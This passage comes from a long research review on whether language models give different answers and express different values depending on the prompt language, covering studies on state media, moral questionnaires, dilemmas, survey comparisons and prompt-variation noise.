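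Both sets of results show that the prompt language causes a difference, since the researchers asked the same models the same questions. They do not show that state media is the reason. For commercial models, the researchers infer this from the memorized phrases and the Llama experiment. Other explanations remain possible, such as later training by the developers that affected Chinese and English answers differently. The measure is also relative, so the gap would look the same if Chinese text were neutral about the government and English text unusually hostile. The researchers say that none of their studies could prove the claim alone.

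### Press freedom in 37 countries

In the sixth study, Waight and colleagues tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. They chose 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their main language, so that much of the text in that language would come from a single media system. They asked questions about each country's leaders and institutions in both that language and English, about 135 per country according to the companion page *Cross-National Audit*. Where the press was less free, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to those in power than answers in English. In countries with the freest press, the answers differed little between the two languages.

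The researchers call this result correlational. The choice of language changes the answers within each country, but press freedom was not randomly assigned, and countries with controlled media differ from others in many ways. Some have languages with little text online, in which a model may fall back on bland or official-sounding phrases. English-language newspapers may also be harsher on authoritarian governments than on democratic ones, which would widen the gap by making the English answers more critical.

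The selection also leaves out languages that many countries share, such as Arabic and Spanish. Speakers of these languages can read foreign newspapers that do not depend on the local government, and a model can learn from them too. The study therefore covers the languages whose text a single government has the best chance of shaping.

### Differences in everyday conversations

Opinions about governments are a special case, because states have a strong interest in them. Anthropic's study of real conversations covers a much wider range of subjects, including job decisions and conflicts with friends. It drew on 309,815 conversations in which a user gave Claude a subjective task, with about 5,000 for each of three models in each of 20 languages.

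The researchers took the list of values from Huang and colleagues and grouped those with similar meanings by hand, which left 339. Claude then marked which of the 339 appeared in each conversation. The researchers used dimensionality reduction, a statistical technique, to find values that tend to appear together and arrange them along a few axes. For example, replies that express warmth often express encouragement too, and less often express accuracy.

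| Axis | Languages furthest towards the first pole | Languages furthest towards the second pole |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Arabic | English |
| Warmth or rigor | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Depth or brevity | English | Arabic |
| Candor or execution | Dutch | Indonesian |

Claude expressed warmth in Hindi and Arabic through polite language, humour and praise for the user's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. In Dutch, its candour included admitting its own errors, and in Indonesian, "execution" meant a more polished and confident answer. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of the plan's quality.

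The analysis controlled for users' requests and expressed values, so these differences are not simply Claude mirroring friendlier users. However, the control depends on how good the labels are, and a polite form of address could influence a reply without being labeled as a value.

The labels are open to question because a Claude model, Sonnet 4.6, assigned them to conversations with Claude. If it recognizes warmth more readily in Hindi than in Russian, some of the difference comes from the labelling. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* notes that Anthropic checked for this with 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but could not rule out a remaining bias. The axes also capture only 15% of the variation, and the two ends of an axis are not always true opposites, since a reply can be both candid and polished.

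The axes describe Claude's manner rather than its moral verdicts, which is the larger problem for the second view. A warm reply about divorce can support a separation or advise against it. The study also does not identify the cause of the differences. Anthropic suggests that its training for consistent values may work better in languages with plenty of data, and that some languages may be overrepresented in professional writing. The first suggestion would attribute the differences to gaps in training, while the second fits the view that the text in each language influences the model.

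### Moral topics and practical advice

A small test from March 2026, *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?*, comes closer to measuring moral positions. It asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score topics from 0 to 100 by how important and positive they are for society. It used four languages and took 20 samples for each combination. With Arabic prompts, scores were generally lower for homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, and generally higher for Islam, Christianity and religion. Scores for gender equality, democracy and free speech changed comparatively little.

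The results in Arabic fit the second view. Other results are harder to explain by the text in a language. Sonnet 4.6 refused all 20 requests in Hindi but answered in the other languages, which looks more like an effect of safety training than of Hindi writing. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 gave homosexuality relatively high scores in Chinese. The two larger models varied more between languages than the smaller ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test also had no survey data for comparison, and its question combines importance and positivity, though a person can think a topic important without thinking it positive.

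Language can also affect answers to questions with no obvious moral content. Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, wrote 20 requests for advice on matters such as sleep, savings and job interviews, and gave them to five open models in English, Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese. They translated all the answers into English and asked another model which of six cultures each one reflected. In most cases it chose the culture associated with the original language, so the answers differed in more than the language they were written in.

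What survived may not have been values. The judge could rely on idioms as well as references to religion, family or tradition, and it had to pick one of the six cultures even if an answer showed no sign of any. The questions were not entirely neutral either, since one gives the price of a house in lakhs, an Indian unit of 100,000. Answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were also consistently worse than those in English, Chinese and Portuguese, so a Swahili speaker may get advice that seems more African but is less useful.

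Jain and Chopra also tested one model, Qwen3-14B, on more than 750 factual questions about customs in 29 regions. Its accuracy on a given country depended on the prompt language. Adding random characters to the questions did not produce comparable differences, so the effect was not just the instability that any prompt change can cause. This supports part of the proposed mechanism, because it suggests that a language makes some cultural knowledge easier for a model to use. However, the questions tested whether the model knew the customs, not whether it endorsed them.

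### Tests that found little or mixed effects

Some researchers have looked for general cultural tendencies instead of opinions on particular topics. MIT Sloan describes a study in which Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Zhang gave psychological tests to OpenAI's GPT and Baidu's ERNIE. Both models put more emphasis on independence and analytic thinking in English, and more on interdependence and holistic (more context-sensitive) thinking in Chinese. These differences match those that psychologists have reported between Americans and Chinese.

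In *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, Sun and Wang (2025) tried to replicate Lu and colleagues' study with eight models and more questions, and found that prompt language had a minimal effect overall. A few models differed between languages on particular tests, but none did so consistently. Lu and colleagues had not released their questions, so Sun and Wang wrote new ones based on the same psychological scales.

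Their result seriously challenges the idea that a model adopts a stable Chinese or American outlook depending on the language, but it is less decisive than it first appears. In one of the four main experiments, the models had to answer as an "average Chinese person" in both languages, and this framing could easily hide an effect of the language. The models also had to justify their answers, which Lu and colleagues had not required. Neither point explains the weak effects in all the experiments.

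Other work suggests that the effect depends on the model. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), users stated their country and wrote either in English or in their own language. Switching to their own language moved Claude's answers towards collectivist values and Gemini's towards personal autonomy. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) gave models dilemmas about Chinese social values in six languages and found that preferences varied with both the language and the model. The text available in a language is broadly the same for every developer, so it can't by itself explain why Claude's and Gemini's answers moved in opposite directions.

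### Do the answers suit the speakers better?

The strongest version of the view also needs evidence that a model's answers in each language fit the values of the community that speaks it, and most of these studies did not measure this. Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, come closest to measuring it for Arabic. They collected 1,623 Arabic prompts on topics where they expected Arab and Western views to differ, such as modesty, family and religious practice. Native speakers from five Arab countries then rated six models' answers from 1 (strongly inappropriate) to 5 (fully appropriate) and explained each rating.

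All but one of the models scored lower when asked the same questions in English. This supports the view that each language brings out different values, since answers in Arabic came closer to what Arabic speakers found appropriate. However, the comparison used an automatic scorer trained on the Arabic ratings, so some of the drop could come from how the scorer handles English.

Arabic prompts did not close the gap. Google's Gemini 3.1 averaged 3.84 and GPT-5 averaged 3.55, with GPT-5 averaging only 2.49 on vice and prohibited conduct. Raters cited secular or Western framing in 28% of Gemini's low scores and 33% of GPT-5's. They also objected when the models stayed neutral on questions the raters considered settled. Adding one sentence that told Gemini to answer from Arabic cultural norms raised its overall score to 4.57, so prompting in Arabic alone had brought out only part of what the model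 could do.

These ratings measure agreement with widely recognized norms, not with what each speaker believes. On the most contested prompts, raters split between 1 and 5 and gave coherent reasons on both sides. An answer that follows the conventional norm may suit many Arabic speakers and still misrepresent the others.

### Whose values the text records

Even if text in a language influences a model, that text does not reflect the values of all the language's speakers equally. People who publish a lot online contribute far more of it than people who rarely write, and an editor or official may influence a model more than thousands of readers who never post anything. If professional writing dominates the text in some language, as Anthropic suggests may happen, a model could learn the manners of offices and newspapers but little of how families talk at home.

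A government can add favourable articles to the text, as the Chinese state does, and it can also censor critical ones. Researchers could count the added material in CulturaX, but nobody can count articles that people never wrote. A model trained on what remains may give a pro-government answer in the local language even if many speakers privately disagree. Surveys only partly solve this problem, because people who fear punishment may also hide their views from an interviewer. A close match between a model and a survey could mean that both reflect the same pressure.

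A country's restrictions on speech can also affect a model's answers when the language stays the same. Osmonbekov describes tests by Meta's Oversight Board in which researchers in Australia sent identical political requests about ten countries to ten commercial models. On average, the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism of countries with restrictive speech laws, and 14% for freer countries. When Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticize the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, its written reasoning nearly always mentioned criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarchy. Some apparent effects of language may therefore come from what a model has learned about the country.

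Publishers with competing interests can write in the same language, as Persian shows. In an audit of how models answer questions about Iran, Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer* classified the Persian sites that the models cited by who runs and funds them. The categories include the Iranian state, agencies linked to the Revolutionary Guards, licensed newspapers, opposition organizations and outlets with foreign state funding, such as BBC Persian. The cited sites may not be in the models' training text, but the same kinds of publishers write much of what a model could learn from. An answer in Persian could follow any of these publishers without reflecting what most people in Iran think.

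Governments may have less reason to control what people read about divorce or duties to parents, so text on these subjects may better reflect ordinary opinion. But the six studies of state media did not cover such questions, so they can't show whether a model's answers on family life match the views of people who speak the language.

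## The case that answers shift with language without following its speakers

A model's answers can change with the prompt language for reasons unrelated to the people who speak it. The model may confuse two words, tend to pick the first option, or process the language too poorly to interpret the question. According to the third view, causes like these produce much of the difference between answers in different languages.

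Differences between a model's answers in different languages might be mostly noise, in which case rewording a question in Turkish would change the answer about as much as translating it into Polish. Or the differences might be steady but not match those between the languages' speakers. For example, a model could always condemn something in Arabic that it accepts in English, although Arabic speakers are no stricter about it than English speakers. Either way, community fit would be poor, and retained difference could take almost any value, including a negative one. To detect noise, researchers have to ask the same question many times within one language. To rule out the second possibility, they also need the speakers' own answers, and few studies have both kinds of data.

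### Early tests in five and ten languages

In an early experiment, the multilingual model XLM-R gave moral statements almost the same scores in five languages, but it had been trained on translated sentence pairs, which make a model represent different languages more similarly. Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022), in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, repeated the test with a version that had not seen such pairs. Their method finds the direction in a model's internal numbers along which sentences about good and bad actions differ most, then scores any sentence by its position along that direction, from about −1 (bad) to 1 (good). The correlations between scores in different languages ranged from 0.78 to 0.95, so the languages differed somewhat.

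The researchers scored film subtitles in matching English–German and English–Czech pairs and read the 500 pairs with the largest gaps in each comparison. Most of these gaps looked like errors. XLM-R scored the German "Pures Gift" ("pure poison") at 0.65 and the English at −0.69, probably because the German word for poison looks like the English word "gift". A threat to strangle someone scored 0.90 in German and −0.62 in English. In Czech, sentences with the word for "generous" received negative scores, and those with the word for "crowbar" received very positive ones.

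Hämmerl and colleagues also had the models score the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The results differed between languages but did not follow the pattern of human answers from Germany, the Czech Republic, the United States or China. Those human samples came mostly from universities and leaned left, so they allow only a rough comparison. XLM-R is also a small model that cannot hold a conversation, and a current chatbot is unlikely to mistake poison for a present. The subtitle results are still a useful warning, because a correlation of 0.8 between two languages doesn't show whether the remaining difference comes from culture or from misreading.

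Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024), in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, used far more human data. It came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people from 233 countries and territories made about 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare. Based on those decisions, countries had fallen into Western, Eastern and Southern groups. The researchers put 6,500 of these dilemmas to twelve models in ten languages. Five models refused or failed so often that they were dropped, and three of the others answered more or less at random.

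The preferences of the remaining four models varied with the language, but no model reproduced the three human groups. Gemini 1.0 Pro came closest to people's preferences, with an average error of 0.30, barely better than the 0.32 to 0.34 of the three models that answered at random. The other three of these four did worse than chance. Llama 3 70B did worst, with an error of 0.67. In every group of languages, it tended to spare fewer people over more, and pets over humans. That is nearly the reverse of what people choose, and the same pattern would appear if the model had answered whom to save when the question was whom to hit.

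Across all the models, 38% of Arabic sessions contained a blocked prompt or an unusable answer, compared with 1% of English sessions. The cultural comparison is also loose, because Spanish was the only language in the "Southern" group. The study shows that these models' choices depended on language and did not match human choices, but it can't establish whether this reflects odd preferences or a poor grasp of the task.

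### A moral questionnaire in eight languages

Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo. Respondents rate 36 statements from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("describes me extremely well"), and the ratings yield a score for each of six moral foundations. Each model completed the official translations 100 times in Arabic, Chinese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Russian and Spanish.

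Language affected the scores on all six foundations, and its effect depended on the model. Aksoy concludes that models adapt to each language and do not impose English norms on the others. The results support this less well than they seem to, because most differences from English were small, as one would expect if English norms did carry over. Spanish was the main exception.

Aksoy also compared the average scores in English, French, Spanish and Russian with those in Arabic, Farsi, Chinese and Japanese. The table shows the first average minus the second.

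| Model | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.37 | −0.48 | +0.04 | +0.07 | −0.22 | +0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +0.63 | −0.08 | +0.92 | +0.57 | +0.34 | +0.32 |
| Mistral NeMo | +0.84 | +0.26 | +0.60 | +0.47 | +0.27 | +0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.45 | +0.24 | +0.45 | +0.69 | +0.68 | +0.19 |

Mistral NeMo and Llama 3.1 gave higher ratings on every moral foundation in the four European languages. This looks more like a general tendency to choose higher numbers in some languages than a change in moral priorities, such as valuing loyalty more and equality less. On authority, GPT-4o-mini moved in the opposite direction from the other three models. If the models were learning speakers' values from text in each language, they should at least have moved in the same direction.

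For six of the languages, Aksoy compared the models' answers with those of 100 human respondents in each language. The models came closest to people in English and deviated most in Arabic and Japanese. So the models' answers changed in Arabic and Japanese, but not in a way that made them match those languages' speakers.

### Dilemmas judged by native speakers

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, gave models dilemmas to decide instead of asking them to describe themselves in a questionnaire. The 2026 revision covers 13 open models and six languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The most useful of its four datasets, UniMoral, has 194 dilemmas per language, each with a choice between two actions. Native speakers judged the dilemmas in their own language, and the majority's choice counts as the right answer. The comparison therefore directly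 measures how well a model's choices match those of the language's speakers, and it does not depend on translation.

The researchers report weighted F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how often a model gives each answer correctly. If both answers are equally common, tossing a coin scores about 0.5 and always giving the same answer scores about 0.33. The models averaged 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

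This is strong evidence against the idea that asking in a language brings out its speakers' values, since the scores should then have been similar in all six languages. But the Arabic and Hindi scores are so low that they probably don't reflect a different morality either. A model that consistently applied American judgments to Hindi dilemmas would still score above chance, because Americans and Hindi speakers agree on many questions. Some results on the translated datasets are lower still. On questions about duties, Gemma 4 26B scored 0.94 in English and 0.13 in Hindi, which suggests that something went wrong with the output.

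The paper's worked example shows both kinds of failure. Someone has stopped exercising with a trainer because the trainer is taking a break after overworking, and the model has to classify that excuse as reasonable or unreasonable. It accepted the excuse in English, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. In Arabic it rejected the excuse on the grounds that the trainer could no longer train effectively. In Hindi it gave no answer that the scoring program could read. It's hard to think of a difference between Arab and Spanish values that would explain why the model rejected the excuse in Arabic but accepted it in Spanish.

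One of the translated datasets came from China and used Chinese annotators' judgments as the standard. The models scored highest on it in Russian, at 0.51, with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind. Farid and colleagues treat this as further evidence that models do not match annotators' judgments better in the annotators' own language. However, 0.51 on a two-way choice is about what guessing would score, so the order of the languages means little here.

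The explanations varied less than the verdicts. The researchers had another model rate how strongly each explanation by Qwen 3.5 27B, the best model overall, drew on ten ethical theories. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences, ranked first in every language except Hindi, where duty-based ethics did. The researchers also tested whether the human annotators' own moral priorities predicted the models' choices. Concern about care did not predict them in any language, and no priority predicted them in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. With only 194 dilemmas per language, the test could easily have missed a modest connection.

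For one model, OLMo 2 32B, Farid and colleagues could search the training data for phrases that also appeared in its answers. The matching web pages were mostly in the language of the answer, at about 97% for English, 89% for Chinese and 85% for Spanish. A shared phrase does not prove that a page influenced a judgment, and only about 3% of the words in the English answers matched. Still, on the second view, local text should bring local values with it, and this model's answers fit local speakers' judgments poorly even though the matching text was mostly local.

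### One question asked in 5,760 ways

None of these studies shows how large a difference between languages has to be before it stands out from the ordinary instability of a model's answers. Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) designed the experiment in *Polyglots or Multitudes?* to measure this. They call a model a "polyglot" if it gives the same answer in every language and a "multitude" if it behaves like a collection of single-language models with different values.

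They took their questions from the European Values Study, whose national teams had translated them for interviews. This avoided machine translation, which most earlier work had relied on. The languages were Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. They matched 142 questions across all eight and used the 24 with five answer options, such as "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly" with a neutral midpoint.

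They then varied details that should not matter. They combined the 120 possible orders of the five options with two kinds of option label, three ways of ending the prompt (with nothing, a space or a new line) and the eight languages, which makes 120 × 2 × 3 × 8 = 5,760 versions of each question. A model's answer was the option label to which it gave the highest probability. This method involves no randomness, so a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. More than thirty open models answered ten of the questions, and the seven most consistent ones also answered the other 14.

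The researchers measured consistency in two ways. Plurality agreement is the share of versions that received the most common answer. Entropy also takes account of how the remaining answers are spread:

entropy = −(sum over the answers of *p* × log₂ *p*)

Here *p* is the share of versions that received a given answer. Entropy is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Suppose three models each answer eight versions of a question.

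| Answers | Plurality agreement | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 agree | 100% | 0 bits |
| 4 agree, 4 disagree | 50% | 1 bit |
| 4 agree, 2 agree strongly, 1 neutral, 1 disagree | 50% | 1.75 bits |

The last two models have the same plurality agreement, but the bottom one's answers are more scattered and so harder to predict. They are also less contradictory than they look, since six of the eight are on the same side. Labat and colleagues therefore repeated their calculations with only three categories: agree, neutral and disagree. This raises the bottom model's agreement to 75%, while the evenly split model's stays at 50%.

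Mutual information measures how much knowing one factor, such as the language, reduces this entropy. If the evenly split model agreed in all four French versions and disagreed in all four Czech ones, knowing the language would remove the full one bit of uncertainty. If it agreed in two of the four versions in each language, knowing the language would remove none. The researchers calculated mutual information for language, option order, labels and endings. The table gives the averages over all 24 questions for the seven most consistent models.

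| Model | Plurality agreement | Entropy (bits) | Removed by knowing the language | Removed by knowing the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.3% | 1.49 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 58.8% | 1.45 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 50.5% | 1.76 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 44.6% | 1.79 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 43.7% | 1.79 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Mistral NeMo | 40.9% | 1.85 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
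| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.2% | 1.91 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Even the best model gave its most common answer to only 59% of the versions of a question, compared with about 20% for random answers. On the three-category scale its consistency was 77%, so many of the changes were between "agree" and "agree strongly".

Language and option order each account for between 11% and 20% of the uncertainty, so translating a question has about the same effect as shuffling its options. This supports the idea that much of the variation is noise, but Labat and colleagues point out that the comparison overstates the effect of order. There are 120 orders and only eight languages, so each order is represented by 48 versions of a question and each language by 720, and small groups tend to look distinctive by chance. After an adjustment for the number of groups, language was roughly 1.6 to 2.4 times as informative as order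 in all seven models, which indicates that the prompt language does more than add random variation.

In the same figures, the separate effects of language, order, labels and endings add up to less than 40% of the uncertainty in every model. Since each exact prompt has a fixed answer, the rest must come from combinations, such as an order of options that changes the answer in Portuguese but not in German. A researcher who tested each language with only one order could easily mistake such a combination for a difference in values.

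Most of the other models were much worse. Gemma 2 27B without instruction tuning had a plurality agreement of 21%. Knowing the order of the options removed 1.2 bits of the uncertainty about its answer, while knowing the language removed almost none, so it was mostly choosing by position. The untuned Llama 3.1 70B behaved similarly, with 28% agreement on the first ten questions. The tuned version reached 63% on those questions, and the effect of language rose from 0.02 bits to 0.24. Differences between languages became visible only once the model responded to the content of the questions.

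### Agreement on some questions, a split on others

The averages hide large differences between questions. All seven models, in all eight languages, mostly disagreed that men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. Except for two neutral results from Qwen 2.5 7B, they also mostly agreed that homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples, and that they would give part of their income to prevent pollution.

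Language mattered most for four statements about work and family:

- To develop your talents fully, you need a job.
- Caring for a seriously ill parent is mainly the adult child's duty.
- Work should always come first, even at the cost of spare time.
- Having children is a duty to society.

Knowing the language reduced the entropy of answers by 0.38 to 0.56 bits on these questions, compared with 0.12 to 0.15 bits on the three uniform ones. Even so, much noise remained. On the priority of work and the duty to have children, the three-category entropy averaged about 1.35 bits, and language accounted for less than a third of it. Llama 3.1 70B, the most consistent model overall, answered the question about work almost at random.

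Labat and colleagues suggest that preference tuning may explain the contrast. Developers train models to avoid harmful answers, and the instructions for that work usually cover discrimination against women and gay people but are less likely to cover whether work should come before leisure. On this account, the model gives the same answer in every language where tuning has set one, and elsewhere its answer depends on what it learned from text in each language. This fits most of the results well, but the experiment did not vary the tuning. It fits less well with the answers on whether employers should prefer nationals to immigrants, which conflicted between languages even though that question also concerns discrimination. The conflict may be due to the wording, since the English version refers to British people and the other versions name other nationalities.

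The uniform answers favour the first view on those topics, since publics in different countries disagree strongly about homosexuality and one answer cannot match them all. For work and family, the results fit either the second view or the third. If a model assigns the care of a sick parent to the children in one language but not in another, its answers might match the views of both publics or of neither. Labat and colleagues did not compare the answers with those of survey respondents, so their study can show that answers differ systematically between languages but not whether those differences match the ones between publics. All eight languages are European, and results for Arabic or Hindi could be quite different.

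### What a forced choice records

A wider objection is that most of this evidence, including much of the evidence for the other two views, comes from asking models to pick an answer from a list, which may not resemble what they would write. People rarely ask a chatbot to choose a number from 1 to 10. They describe a situation and get several paragraphs back. In an extreme case, Aksoy told the models not to explain themselves and never to use words such as "cannot", "however" or "unfortunately", which rules out most ways of expressing doubt. *GYROval* (2026) cites a check in which five of six free-text answers from GPT-4 took no side, though a forced choice would have recorded a preference in all six.

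The procedure can also change the conclusion when the questions stay the same. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) gave four small models 143 prompts based on the World Values Survey in English, German and Czech. He varied whether the model gave only a number or reasoned first, and whether it always chose the most probable next word or picked one at random, weighted by probability. He measured the average squared difference from a public's mean answers, with all answers rescaled from 0 to 1. On this measure, the American and British publics differ by 0.009, and the German and Iranian publics by 0.069.

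When a Mistral model reasoned before answering and sampled its words at random, its distance from Americans was 0.022, about the distance between two Western countries. When it still reasoned first but always chose the most probable word, the distance was 0.188, far more than between Germans and Iranians. A researcher could have reported either that the model answers like an American or that it resembles nobody, depending on how it chose its words.

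A model can also match a population's average answers without matching how those answers correlate. For example, people who want a larger role for religion may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický treated each run of a model as one respondent and compared these correlations across models and human populations. In the setting where Mistral came closest to the American averages, its pattern of correlations was further from the American one than any two of the human populations were from each other.

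In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) tested open answers directly. They asked five models to answer ten World Values Survey questions as an educated, middle-class man from Bangladesh, Germany or the United States would. They used four formats: the usual list of options, the same list reversed, an open question requiring a clear stance, and an open question with no requirements. GPT-4o then matched the free answers to the survey's options.

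With English prompts, reversing the list cut GPT-4o's matches with the Bangladeshi answers from eight of the ten questions to four. Kabir and colleagues also conclude that models fit cultures better when they can answer freely, but their results are mixed. Llama 3.3, answering as an American, rose from two matches to five, while DeepSeek-R1, answering as a German, fell from seven to three. In English, the usual list gave the best fit in a third of cases, compared with about a quarter expected by chance among four formats. The figures for Bengali prompts largely repeat the English ones, shifted by one column, so they are probably a copying error and can't show whether the format matters more in some languages. *GYROval* describes the direction of the format's effect as disputed.

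A list of options biases comparisons between languages only if it distorts a model's answers more in some languages than in others. It seems to do so, given the 38% of failed sessions in Arabic and the combined effects of language and order in Labat and colleagues' data. But questionnaires are not the only source of language effects. Lim and Röttger also found them when models wrote letters, reports and stories about Chinese political issues without having to choose an option. Similar evidence about divorce or duties to parents would do more to settle the matter than another questionnaire.

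### Do larger models solve the problem?

Labat and colleagues' results partly support the usual reply that instability is a weakness of small or untuned models and will fade. Their two steadiest models were also the two largest tuned ones, and the smallest models were close to random. But some large tuned models were still unstable, with plurality agreement of only 25% for Gemma 2 27B and 23% for Aya Expanse 32B. On the three-category scale, Qwen 2.5 7B was steadier than Qwen 2.5 32B, so some of the apparent gain from size came from choosing more reliably between "agree" and "agree strongly".

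The models in that study date from 2024, and far more capable ones have appeared since. Farid and colleagues included some from 2026. In the Qwen 3.5 family, larger models did better in most languages, with the largest gains in Arabic and Hindi. In the Gemma 4 family, the largest model did worse in Arabic and Hindi than some of the smaller ones. These are all open models of modest size, so their results are weak evidence about the strongest commercial systems.

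Making models more consistent across versions of a question would remove only the noise. A model that gives one answer to every version in Czech and another to every version in German may still disagree with both Czechs and Germans. Consistency would make it easier to tell whether answers follow a language's speakers, because the order of the options could no longer explain any remaining difference between Czech and German. The European Values Study has already asked Czechs and Germans the same questions, so the models' answers could be compared with theirs.

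## Whether the shared values are anglophone

Bram Bulté and Ayla Rigouts Terryn made that kind of comparison for 11 countries in *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Computational Linguistics, July 2026). The ten models they tested closely resembled one another and gave answers that shared a common core across languages. These results don't show that the core is anglophone, since it could be specifically American, common to prosperous, secular countries in general, or a mixture produced by tuning that no population holds.

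### Closest to four publics

The models came from the United States (two Claude models, three from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B), France (Mistral Large) and China (DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen). Bulté and Rigouts Terryn questioned them in late 2024 and April 2025. When a prompt named no perspective, the models switched between answering as a person and as a program. GPT-4, for example, sometimes rated leisure time "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", the latter on the grounds that an AI does not need any. The researchers therefore based their comparisons on prompts that asked for the perspective of "a human" or of a person of a given nationality.

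To measure fit, they correlated the models' average answers with each public's on 23 World Values Survey questions that varied enough between countries. A correlation near 1 means that the models give high and low ratings to the same things as the public does. The overall level doesn't affect the correlation, so a public that rates three acts 2, 3 and 4 correlates perfectly with a model that rates them 6, 7 and 8. The table shows results for prompts that asked for "a human" perspective, so that only the language changed.

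| Prompt language | Country paired with the language | United States | Germany | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.26 (Egypt) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Hindi | 0.25 (India) | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Russian | 0.23 (Russia) | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Chinese | 0.38 (China) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Japanese | 0.74 (Japan) | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| English | 0.82 (United States) | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

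In Hindi, the models' answers matched American opinion far better than Indian opinion. The Egyptian figure is less certain, because interviewers in Egypt did not ask four of the questions, all about sex. Across all 11 languages, the models' answers matched opinion in Germany, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan much better than opinion in any other country.

Japanese respondents' answers to these questions correlate strongly with those of the other three publics, so a model that resembles Germans will also resemble the Japanese, whether or not it has learned anything from Japanese text. The same overlap makes it hard to call the shared values American. Even in English, the models fitted Americans only 0.01 better than Germans or the Dutch, and in Russian and Chinese they fitted Germans better than Americans.

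The United States was also the only English-speaking country in the sample. If the shared values were anglophone, models should fit Britons, Australians and English-speaking Nigerians better than they fit equally secular or religious people in non-English-speaking countries. This study could not test that. Tao and colleagues included more countries, and GPT-4o was closest to the Finnish public on their map.

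### More tolerant than the publics they resemble

Scores can correlate highly and still differ greatly in level, so the next table compares averages on the survey's scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). The models' figures are averages over all the prompts aimed at a country, with and without a cultural framing.

| | Americans | Models for the US | Dutch | Models for the Netherlands | Turks | Models for Turkey |
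|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 6.50 | 9.93 | 9.03 | 9.98 | 2.08 | 7.87 |
| Divorce | 6.60 | 7.03 | 8.19 | 6.93 | 4.40 | 5.84 |
| Abortion | 5.07 | 5.76 | 7.64 | 6.59 | 2.57 | 5.28 |
| Sex before marriage | 6.72 | 7.29 | 8.83 | 7.98 | 2.35 | 5.45 |

The models were more accepting of homosexuality than even the Dutch, but less accepting than the Dutch of divorce and abortion. They retained 26% of the human difference between the Netherlands and Turkey on abortion, 29% on divorce, 30% on homosexuality and 39% on sex before marriage, even though most of these prompts named a nationality.

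Religion was an exception. Asked how important it is in life, from 1 (very) to 4 (not at all), the models averaged 1.89 in Arabic and 3.43 in Chinese. Egyptians averaged 1.03 and Chinese people 3.25. Changing only the language therefore reproduced 69% of the difference between the two populations. Individual models varied widely. GPT-4o exaggerated the difference (130%), while DeepSeek-V3 reversed it (−23%), rating religion as slightly less important in Arabic than in Chinese.

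On other questions, the models' answers differed sharply from Americans'. The models put protecting the environment ahead of economic growth in 98% of their answers, whereas more than half of American respondents chose the economy. Asked which qualities children should learn at home, 30% of Americans included religious faith in their top five, but the models never did when answering for the United States. Part of that gap may be because faith came near the end of a list that the researchers did not shuffle.

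On 23 of the 63 items, the models' average was close to the middle of the scale. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn suggest that this is because developers deliberately tuned the models towards inoffensive answers. Erratic answers would also average out near the middle, but repeated runs of the same prompt gave the same answer about 87% of the time, so chance variation between runs is not the main reason. The order of the options could still be the main reason, since it had a large effect in Labat and colleagues' experiment.

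The ranking of the answers is therefore broadly Western, but their levels don't match those of any public in the sample. Calling the values "American" is too narrow, and whether they are anglophone is mostly untested.

### Naming a country works better than using its language

The same experiment compared prompt language with cultural framing on two measures. The first is how strongly the models' answers to a given question correlate with the publics' answers across countries. The second is how strongly the models' answers for a given country correlate with that public's answers across all 23 questions. The figures are averages of these correlations.

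| Prompt | Across countries, Hofstede's dimensions | Across countries, World Values Survey | Across questions, World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local language, no nationality | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
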